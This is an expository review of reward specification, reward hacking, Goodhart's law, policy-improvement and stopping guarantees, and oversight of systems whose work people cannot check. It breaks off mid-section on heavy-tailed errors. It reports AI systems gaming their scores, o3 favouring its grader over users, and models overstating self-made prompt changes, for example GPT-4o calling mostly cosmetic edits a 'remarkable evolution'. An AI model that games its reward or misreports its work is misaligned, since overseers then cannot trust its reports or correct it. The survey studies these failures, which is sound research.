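# Reward specification and verification when humans cannot check the objective

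## Specified objectives, intended objectives and what people can check

Reward specification is the choice of the score that an AI system learns to raise. Developers build most current AI systems partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the systems so that high-scoring outputs become more common. The score is usually a stand-in for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing automated tests as a stand-in for working code.

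The *intended objective*, or true objective, is what the designers want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *specified objective*, or proxy, is the score that training raises instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes r⋆(x, y) for the true worth of an output y in answer to a request x, and r̃(x, y) for the score. It calls a score misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as r⋆. Almost any practical score is misspecified in this sense. How much trouble this causes depends on how strongly training optimizes the score and on whether anyone notices when the score diverges from the intended objective.

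If a chess program is trained on the wrong objective, somebody notices because the program loses. Suppose instead that a health ministry asks an AI whether it should pay for a new malaria vaccine, and the AI searches the literature and writes a forty-page report with two hundred citations. A reader who cannot redo the research scores the report, and the AI is trained on that score. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses nearly the same example of a big report on public policy or scientific experiments, which people can do little to correct or improve if they do not understand the science.

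Developers already train systems of this kind. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, note that there is no definitive correct report to compare with, and that paying people to annotate reports costs too much. They treat report quality as a latent function, meaning that they assume it exists but cannot observe it directly. They train on scores from an AI evaluator that selects grading criteria for each question. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) similarly pairs each training question with a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the answer.

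### From people's comparisons to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and a *reward* is a number that the training algorithm uses as a measure of how well an action went. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat. Its policy might be to switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F, and its reward might be one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random, and training makes the actions that earn points more likely. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the reward is usually one number for the whole reply.

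A thermometer reading is enough to compute the thermostat's reward, but no instrument measures how good a report is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments as a substitute. The standard method, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. The developers then show readers two reports on the same question and ask which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparisons avoid the problem of inconsistent numerical scores, and that asking a person about every output would cost too much. The developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them.

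The reward model gives each report a number r. Two such numbers yield a prediction about the reader's choice:

P(reader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make readers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P over those choices. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. It predicts which report a reader will pick, whether or not that report is right. If readers tend to prefer confident prose, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will give confident prose higher scores.

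In the last stage the reward model becomes the specified objective. The policy writes reports on further questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's parameters towards whatever scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Lambert says the penalty is needed because the reward model is at best a proxy, and a policy trained without the penalty will over-optimize it. By his account, InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this last stage, in which no one has to read the outputs. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the updated model's outputs and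 retraining the reward model on them.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For other tasks, they often replace the human reader with an AI judge. Wang and colleagues count all of these as proxies. An AI judge has its own blind spots, and a program that checks only the final answer doesn't check how the model reached it. No such program exists for the vaccine report.

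### When the score and the aim come apart

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Ordinarily, the more bleach the robot uses, the more cleaning it has done. But if its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

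*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the specified objective in a way that fails or harms the intended one. Rogero recalls a simulated claw whose task was to grab a ball. It hovered in front of the ball instead, and the human observer mistook this for success. Rogero writes that simple algorithms found such tricks more or less by accident and that training reinforced them because they scored well, so the claw needed no intention to deceive.

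Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A model that has over-optimised a proxy scores better on new examples too, but it was trained on the wrong score. New test questions will therefore not reveal the problem if the same reward model scores the answers.

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI scientists, observes that a report can score well on quality while individual citations remain unverifiable. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), existing benchmarks for such reports test whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the cited web address exists. If a developer used such a benchmark to reward the report-writing system, some invented addresses might go unpenalized.

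### Why a judge may be unable to check

The *judge* is the person or weaker model whose verdict supplies the training signal. Sometimes the work is too long for the judge to check in the time available, as when a minister's adviser has an afternoon for forty pages and two hundred sources. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) created this situation on purpose in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Excluding one unusually strong participant, the unaided readers got 49% of the answers right.

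More time does not help when the evidence is hidden from the judge. The adviser sees the finished report, but not the searches that the system ran or the contrary studies it found and dropped. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has called for benchmarks in which the judge or reward model does not see every action the system takes. The experiments in *Empirical Progress on Debate* use a purer version, in which the judge must answer questions about a story without access to its text.

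A judge may also have all the evidence and the time to read it, but lack the expertise to assess it. An adviser who has never studied vaccine trials, for example, can read the whole statistical appendix without understanding it. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda gives the example of people who rate code but cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Bowman and colleagues also tested this obstacle, using specialised exam questions. Their participants scored 57% unaided, again excluding one outlier.

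In all these cases, someone with enough time, access or training could supply the right answer. For other tasks there may be no *answer key*, meaning no independent source of correct answers against which to score the judge's verdicts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem, since anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though few could write down the rule. It becomes a problem when human judgement on the task is also systematically flawed, because approval then does not indicate correctness. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. A referee in 1870 had no answer key to check it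 against. What two hundred mixed studies imply for vaccine policy over the next decade may be a similar question, which even a better reader could not necessarily settle.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a limited judge supervise a more capable system. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat. Amodei and colleagues used it for cases where designers can evaluate the true objective, but doing so often is too expensive. Bowman and colleagues use it for supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills, a harder problem because a larger budget no longer solves it. These methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using them in production.

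### An output, a scoring rule and an acquired goal

"Checking an AI system" can mean quite different tasks. The most modest is checking a single output, such as the vaccine report, which a reader can do without being able to write it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that must satisfy J requirements. If an organiser checks one requirement at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI says in its defence. A reader can check citations in a similar way. If the system invented 20 of the report's 200 citations, a reader who looks up ten at random will find at least one invented citation about two times in three. This check does not show whether the conclusion follows from the sources that do exist.

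A separate task is to check the scoring rule itself by finding out whether higher-scoring reports are generally better. A rule can be wrong even when every output looks acceptable. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to score replies higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. A single mention of a goblin is harmless, and a reader checking that reply would probably have accepted it. The fault in the rule became obvious only when several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

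People may also be unable to tell from a system's behaviour in training what goal it has acquired. Two systems might write equally good reports, one because it aims to inform the reader and the other because it aims to please the grader, and they could behave very differently once the grading stops. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) says that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so alignment research in practice concentrates on behaviour. Some evidence comes from an experiment, summarised by Rogero, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, taught OpenAI's model o3 that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The model favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed.

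People usually have to check a scoring rule through single outputs, because nobody has a written version of the intended objective to compare it with. They can judge particular reports as carefully as possible and see whether the scores agree. But the reward model was itself trained on comparisons of particular reports, so a judge's systematic errors can affect both the rule and the test of it. Wang and colleagues also warn that strong optimisation moves a policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data. A rule that did well on last month's reports may do badly on those. Proving that each round of training raises the score does not solve these problems, because it does not show that a higher score is an improvement.

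### Five views and three disputed questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think developers can use a flawed score if they limit how strongly training optimises for it. Others would design the AI to treat its objective as uncertain, as in the "assistance games" that Singapore AISI mentions, where an AI has to infer a user's goals instead of taking a stated objective as final. Supporters of debate think a weak judge can judge strong systems correctly by having them argue against each other. Others would train models on cases that people can judge and rely on the models to generalise to cases that people cannot. Sceptics answer that no check now available establishes that a higher score means more of what people wanted.

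Much of the disagreement is over questions of fact: whether training exploits the evaluator's mistakes or leaves most of them unexploited, whether debate makes weak judges more accurate in experiments, and whether anyone can check work that has no answer key.

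## What an improvement guarantee covers and what it leaves out

An *improvement guarantee* is a proof or test that each update to a policy raises the specified objective. A *direction guarantee* is a proof or test that raising the specified objective also raises the intended one. Reinforcement learning has had improvement guarantees for decades, and people on all sides of the dispute accept them. Direction guarantees are rarer, and the ones described below all require some initial information about the intended objective.

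### The policy improvement theorem

A reinforcement learning system goes through a series of situations, called states. In each state it takes an action and receives a reward. J(π) is the total reward that a policy π receives on average, with a reward t steps away weighted by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Later rewards therefore count for less.

The *advantage* A(s, a) is the extra total reward from taking action a in state s and then returning to the current policy, compared with following the current policy all along. If switching the heater on in a cold room is worth two points more than the untrained thermostat's random choice, the advantage of switching it on is 2. An exact identity links an old policy to any new one:

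J(new) = J(old) + Σ_s d(s) × (average advantage of the new policy's actions in s)

Here d(s) is how often the new policy visits state s, with later visits discounted in the same way. Since d(s) can't be negative, the new policy's total reward is at least as high as the old policy's if its actions have an average advantage of zero or more in every state. This is the policy improvement theorem. The policy iteration algorithm applies it repeatedly, each time computing the advantages and switching to the best action in every state. It stops when no action has a positive advantage, at which point the policy is optimal.

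The difficulty lies in the words "every state". A large system has to estimate advantages from samples, and some estimates will be wrong, so the new policy will probably be worse than the old one somewhere. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, rescued the guarantee by changing the policy only a little at a time. Suppose a candidate policy has a positive average advantage 𝔸 over the states that the old policy visits, even though it is worse in some of them. Instead of switching to the candidate, the algorithm follows it with probability α and follows the old policy otherwise. Then, with J rescaled to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward R,

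J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × (𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)))

where ε is the size of the candidate's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any one state. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty roughly in proportion to α², so a small enough α always leaves a net gain. Take rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.2. Under a rule that Kakade and Langford derive from the bound, the algorithm should follow the candidate half a percent of the time, and J will then rise by at least 0.005.

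Mixing two policies like this is awkward in practice. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any pair of policies, with KL divergence doing the work of α:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × D

L(new) estimates J(new) as if the new policy visited the same states as the old one. D is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, and C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the size of the largest single advantage. If the two policies are the same, D is zero and the right-hand side equals J(old). The maximum of the right-hand side is therefore at least J(old), and the policy that reaches this maximum has an actual J at least as high. Repeatedly choosing that policy never lowers J.

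Schulman and colleagues replaced that algorithm's penalty with a cap on the average KL divergence, because the penalty would make the steps very small. (With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is about 39,600.) They say only that the resulting method "tends to" improve at each step. The theorem also assumes exact values, which a neural network can only approximate. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the approximation errors can make policy iteration oscillate or diverge, even with unlimited data. Real training therefore usually has a weaker guarantee than the theorem's, but the rest of the argument assumes the full guarantee.

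### Every step up, and back to zero

Every quantity in these formulas comes from the reward function r. J is a sum of rewards, A is a difference between such sums, and L, 𝔸 and ε all come from A. Schulman and colleagues call J the "true objective" to distinguish the actual total of the given reward from the estimate L. The intended objective does not appear in the formulas, and the proofs don't require r to be sensible. They hold for a reward function that rewards a cleaning robot for pouring away bleach. They also hold for −r as well as r, so the guarantee can't be evidence about which of the two anybody wanted.

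Suppose, for example, that the value of a vaccine report depends on its amount of supporting detail, x. Detail is useful, but it also makes the conclusion harder to find, so the true value is x − x²/10. The reward model gives x points, and each round of training adds one unit of detail.

| Score x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

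Each of the ten steps raises the score by the same amount, but the true value peaks at 2.5 when x = 5 and falls back to 0 at x = 10. The score therefore gives no sign that the true value starts to fall at the sixth step. A developer who tested the score on reports with x between 0 and 5 would have found that it ranked them perfectly.

Calculus gives the condition for a step to help. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which it rises fastest. For a small step of size δ along the gradient of the score,

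change in true value ≈ δ × (gradient of score · gradient of true value)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point less than 90° apart. If it is negative, the step lowers the true value, and if it is zero, the outcome depends on smaller terms that the formula ignores. In the example, the score's gradient is always 1 and the true value's gradient is 1 − x/5, so the product turns negative after x = 5. The step must also be small for the guarantee to hold. At x = 4.8 the product is still positive, but adding a full unit of detail lowers the true value from 2.496 to 2.436.

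This condition involves two gradients, but a developer can compute only the score's, because the score is a program. To estimate the gradient of the true value, somebody would have to judge whether slightly different policies write slightly better reports, and repeat this as training continued. People can't make those judgements for the vaccine report.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

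In the example above, the true value's gradient reverses, but Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can overshoot even when neither gradient changes. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, again discounting later visits. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each corner is a policy that never randomises.

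A reward function is a direction in this space. The total reward of a policy is the inner product of its point with the reward, so finding the best policy means going as far as possible in the reward's direction, and some corner is always among the best points. Two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when the angle between them is zero. (Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after discarding any part of a reward that makes no difference between policies.)

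Suppose a report-writing system checks its citations with frequency y and states its conclusions without caveats with frequency x, so the possible policies fill a square. Readers benefit from checking and suffer from missing caveats, so the true reward is 2y − x. The reward model rewards both habits, so the score is 2y + x. The gradients of the true reward and the score are about 53° apart, so a small step along the score's gradient increases the true reward everywhere inside the square.

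Training starts with both frequencies at 0.5 and follows the steepest increase in the score. Both frequencies rise, checking twice as fast as omission, until the system checks every citation and omits caveats 75% of the time. By then the true reward has risen from 0.5 to 1.25. Checking can't go above 100%, so training can only raise the score further by dropping the remaining caveats. It continues until the system checks every citation and omits every caveat, which raises the score from 2.75 to 3 but lowers the true reward to 1. Full checking with full caveats would have been best for readers, with a true reward of 2.

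Karwowski and colleagues give the same explanation for the general case. If the angle is under 90° and training starts inside the polytope, the true reward must rise at first. The path bends when it hits a face, and the true reward may fall after a bend. They also prove that the score gained per unit of distance shrinks along the path of steepest ascent, and they argue that this makes a fall more likely as optimisation pressure grows.

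The geometry also explains why a slightly worse proxy can give a much worse result. Suppose the reward model's weight on missing caveats rises gradually from −1, the correct value, towards +1. The error in the score's angle grows smoothly, reaching about 26° as the weight approaches zero, but full training still ends at the readers' best corner. Once the weight passes zero, the final policy jumps to the corner with no caveats.

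Karwowski and colleagues simulated many small environments to find out how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. The environments were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to fall off, branching trees, and random problems with up to 512 states. In each one, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true reward, which rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

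This figure does not carry over to language models. Developers choose their proxies more carefully than a random draw would, which should make drops rarer, but a language model also has vastly more ways to raise a score than an agent on a grid. The figure includes even slight drops, and the other 80.7% are not all successes, since a proxy can lead to a mediocre policy without the true reward falling. The experiment does show that drops are common even when nobody has designed the proxy to be exploitable, though they are far from inevitable.

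### When to stop, and what the rule must know

If the true reward tends to rise before it falls, a developer could stop in time. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when. Training should stop as soon as

score gained per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the score's reward vector

where θ is an upper limit on the angle between the score and the true reward. Once the gain drops below this threshold, there is at least one possible true reward within θ of the score that the next step would lower. While the gain stays above the threshold, no such reward exists.

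In the square, the score's vector has a length of about 2.24. The score rises by that much per unit of distance on the first stretch, but by only 1 along the edge. With θ set to 53°, the threshold is about 1.79. The rate along the edge is below this, so training stops at the edge, where the true reward is highest on the path. If a developer believed the score was at most 20° off, the threshold would be about 0.77. The rate along the edge is above this, so training would continue to the corner and the true reward would fall just as it would without the rule.

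In the simulations, the rule always prevented the drop, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It gives up reward because it protects against every possible true reward within θ, and the actual one is seldom the worst of them.

This direction guarantee is useful where somebody knows θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the accuracy of the method that learned the reward, or from expert judgement of the true reward. They acknowledge that if the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as unrestrained optimisation. For the vaccine report, expert judgement is itself in doubt. The penalties used in RLHF to keep a policy near its starting point also restrain optimisation, but they do not provide this guarantee without a known θ.

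### Why a better proxy is still exploitable

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues ruled out a proxy that is imperfect but safe over the full set of policies. A proxy is *hackable* if switching from some policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. By Karwowski and colleagues' summary, in any environment and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is trivial, and one that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does is in effect the true reward.

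The polytope shows why. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is not zero, moving in some direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A short move in that direction is possible from any policy in the interior, and the policies before and after the move form the required pair. In the square, omitting more caveats while leaving citation checks unchanged is such a move, and it is available from the start. A more accurate proxy leaves fewer of these directions, but some remain even if the angle is only one degree.

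The theorem proves that harmful moves exist, but not that training will find them, which is a question for experiments. It also assumes that the system can choose any policy. If the system could only choose between checking all its citations and checking none, with its use of caveats fixed, the faulty score in the example would rank the two options correctly.

### Objectives that leave something out

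A more specific error is to omit something people care about from the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world where several valued attributes compete for limited resources and the AI's objective includes only some of them. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100.

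The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers include only revenue and engagement, because diversity and well-being are hard to measure. Maximising revenue and engagement gives them about 7.07 each and leaves nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total rises, levels off and then falls, and the eventual loss occurs whichever two attributes the designers choose.

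They also prove that, under two conditions, indefinitely optimising any fixed objective that rises with the attributes it mentions and omits at least one pushes the total value below any given level u. The conditions are that extreme states of the world are always either impossible or bad, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof starts from the state that scores highest on the incomplete objective among all states worth at least u. Reducing an omitted attribute slightly frees some resources for an attribute that the objective mentions, so a higher score is possible. Any state with that higher score must be worth less than u, and a system that keeps optimising will reach such a state.

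This conclusion is much stronger than a drop in 19.3% of cases, and it depends on stronger assumptions, namely that everything competes for the same resources, the omitted attribute can decline almost without limit, and optimisation never stops. A report-writing system whose objective omits readable layout, for example, may lose very little, because layout hardly competes with anything else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found conditions under which an incomplete objective is safe. It should include the attributes that people value most in the current state, relative to the resources they require. If the system also wastes nothing, there is a region around the current state in which a higher score always means a higher true value. People can then let the system work within that region, revise the objective before the system leaves it, and repeat. If the system can also hold the omitted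 attributes constant, this process converges to the best possible state. However, people have to know which attributes matter most at every stage, and the system must not change the world faster than they can react. If the system may waste resources, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

### Gates that approve self-modifications

So far a person has chosen the score and an algorithm has raised it. AI systems now also propose changes to their own prompts, code and tools. An automated gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, decides which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a gate could accept all real improvements and no other changes.

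They proved that no gate can correctly decide, for every program, whether a change is an improvement. The argument works even if a program counts as good simply when it outputs 1 on input 0. Suppose the current program outputs 0 on that input, and a proposed replacement first runs the gate on its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0, so the gate has approved a change that is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has turned down a real improvement. The proof assumes only that the gate always finishes and gives an answer.

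Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs do. They add a way to construct a specific candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. Adding randomness to the gate does not help as long as its error rate is bounded. Hiding the gate's code makes the candidate harder to find, but it still exists. Only the combination of the two requirements is impossible, since a gate that rejects everything never approves a bad change and a gate that accepts everything never misses a good one.

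The guarantee can be restored if the gate measures something more limited. Suppose it runs each program for at most T steps and considers a fixed number of candidates. It can then try them all and return an improvement if there is one. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps. But the gate now guarantees improvement only in the bounded score, which is a program's performance within T steps.

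Moser and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows how far the bounded score can diverge from real performance. A program that solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, has a bounded score of 0 and a true score of 10. If the first update makes it solve one task instantly and give up on another, leaving the other eight as slow as before, the bounded score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. Four more updates of the same kind bring both scores to 5.

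A gate that measured the bounded score perfectly would accept all five updates. This case involves no self-reference or attempt to fool the gate. It resembles the x − x²/10 example, except that the true score falls from the first step.

These are worst-case results. The impossibility proof does not imply that self-improvement fails or that a particular gate works badly. Moser and colleagues built the chain of harmful updates by hand, so it is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces one. The theorems also cover only fully automated gates, which leaves open whether a gate that consults a person would do any better.

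Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would expose the slow successes that the updates discarded. That works when the evaluator lacked time, but it would not help an adviser who can't follow the statistics.

### Searching faster, and changes that make no difference

More search does not correct a wrong target either. Lo and Zhao (2026) study this in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, using a model of evolution. Members of a population choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions leads to offspring. If an action leads to offspring with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members choose that action. Any other share reduces growth, and Lo and Zhao call this reduction *regret*. In their agent-directed version, each generation produces several variants of its behaviour, an evaluator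 keeps the variant closest to its target, and learning then moves that variant part of the way to the target.

Their Theorem 5 covers an evaluator with the wrong target. Regret as the evaluator measures it shrinks towards zero exactly as fast as it would with the right target, and producing more variants makes it shrink faster, but true regret settles above zero. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the best share changes from 0.4 to 0.6. If the evaluator's target is 0.7, the lineage starts at 0.4 with a true regret of 0.081 and moves towards 0.7. True regret falls until the lineage is near 0.6, then rises to 0.023, while measured regret falls throughout.

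The population as a whole recovers because a few of its members had the right behaviour from the start and eventually outgrow the rest, but this can be slow. At the simulations' settings, measured regret would halve in less than one generation on average, while the population's true regret would take about 15 generations to halve in the long run. With a target of 0.61, the mistake would reduce growth far less, but true regret would take roughly 1,650 generations to halve because such a small difference in growth makes selection weak.

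This recovery depends on real outcomes, which affect the population through births, without passing through the evaluator. A training run that uses only the evaluator's scores has no such correction. For a report about vaccine policy over the next decade, real outcomes would arrive long after training ended.

All of these results assume that the measured score at least goes up. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested what happens when models decide for themselves what counts as better. He gave six models, released in 2024 and 2025, tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. A model would draft a new prompt, try it in test conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that no further change was needed. In one condition, the model was told to create a better version of itself.

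To check the adopted changes, Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests and generated fresh answers under the old and new prompts. A judge then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. For GPT-4o, none of the 20 comparisons produced a consistent verdict, although one of its runs had gone through 101 versions. For Grok-4, 12 of 20 comparisons produced no consistent verdict, and the old and new prompts won four each of the rest. The new prompts from Claude Opus 4.5, which made few changes and stopped early, won seven of ten comparisons and lost one.

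Each model judged its own changes, so a more discerning judge might have found differences it missed. The audit was also small, with 76 comparisons across five models and only one answer generated for each side of a comparison. Even so, the models' accounts of their changes look unreliable. GPT-4o described one new version as a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly replaced adjectives and section labels. GPT-5.1's changes often made its answers worse, with the old prompt winning eight comparisons and the new one three. Stroganov also searched 631 of the models' evaluation notes and explanations for their decisions, and found none in which a model considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

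## The view that a flawed objective can be used with restraint and doubt

A reward model that is wrong in places can still be right about most of the differences between a bad vaccine report and a decent one. People who defend training on such a score accept that enough training would exploit its errors. They argue that the early gains are real and that the damage comes mainly from optimising too hard, so a developer who limits the training can keep the gains. They also argue that the score is evidence of what its designer wanted, and that a system that considers why the designer chose it need not follow it in situations the designer never thought about. Since no correct score is available, they compare the result with the model as it was before training.

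### Best-of-n selection and the KL penalty

The simplest form of restraint is *best-of-n* selection. The starting model writes n reports, the reward model scores them, and the reader receives the one with the highest score. The model does not change. Choosing among 16 reports makes any particular report at most 16 times as likely to reach the reader, so a bizarre report that the model would write once in a billion attempts stays very rare. The optimisation pressure, measured as KL divergence, is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000.

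Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further unless the KL penalty limits it. With a penalty of weight λ, the policy that best balances score and penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each report by e^(score/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A report's two-point lead over a rival multiplies the odds in its favour by 7.4 when λ is 1, but by only 1.6 when λ is 4. The penalty doesn't rule out any report, but a report that the starting model rarely produces needs a larger score lead to become likely.

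If the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution, raising the average score by δ standard deviations requires a KL divergence from that model of at least δ²/2 nats. An increase of two standard deviations therefore requires at least 2 nats, and an increase of four requires at least 8. For this reason, researchers often plot results against d, the square root of the KL divergence.

### Where the true score peaks

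Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how soon the gains run out. Human verdicts were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and counted its scores as true. It chose between 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices, and then optimised against each small model while tracking the large model's score. The true score rose and then fell along two curves:

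best-of-n: true gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the true score gains at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd, and returns to zero at e times that distance. Since the KL divergence is d², the gain disappears at four times the KL at the peak with best-of-n and at about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n works best at 4 nats, which means choosing the best of about 150 replies.

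Larger reward models raised the peak and moved it to a higher KL. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model any sooner. That comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

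In their experiments, however, the KL penalty itself raised the reward model's score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the true score. It acted like early stopping, although they caution that this could depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. That paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score.

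Retraining the reward model on new comparisons during training also helps. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if α and β stay the same, covering the same distance d in k stages adds βd log k to the true gain. With β = 0.5 and training stopped at the old peak, four stages would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24. They expect the formula to fail once the stages become too short.

A newer result relates the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simple model

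true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true scores and p the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, so the budget should grow only with the logarithm of M. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's ceiling by just 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth, a curve in √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the smallest proxy's best gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fitted that proxy almost equally well.

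All these experiments treat a model's verdicts as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not cover a second gap, between the labels people give and what they intend. A defender of this view can reply that a ministry could pay experts to review a few dozen reports from each of several stages of training, and stop training at the stage they rate highest. That would work for any fault the experts can recognise.

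### Rare errors that defeat the penalty

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a few outputs become terrible. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the true value plus an error. They show that whether a KL penalty gives any protection depends on how rare very large errors are in the starting model's outputs. The error is *light-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls at least as fast as some exponential function of x, and *heavy-tailed* if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential.

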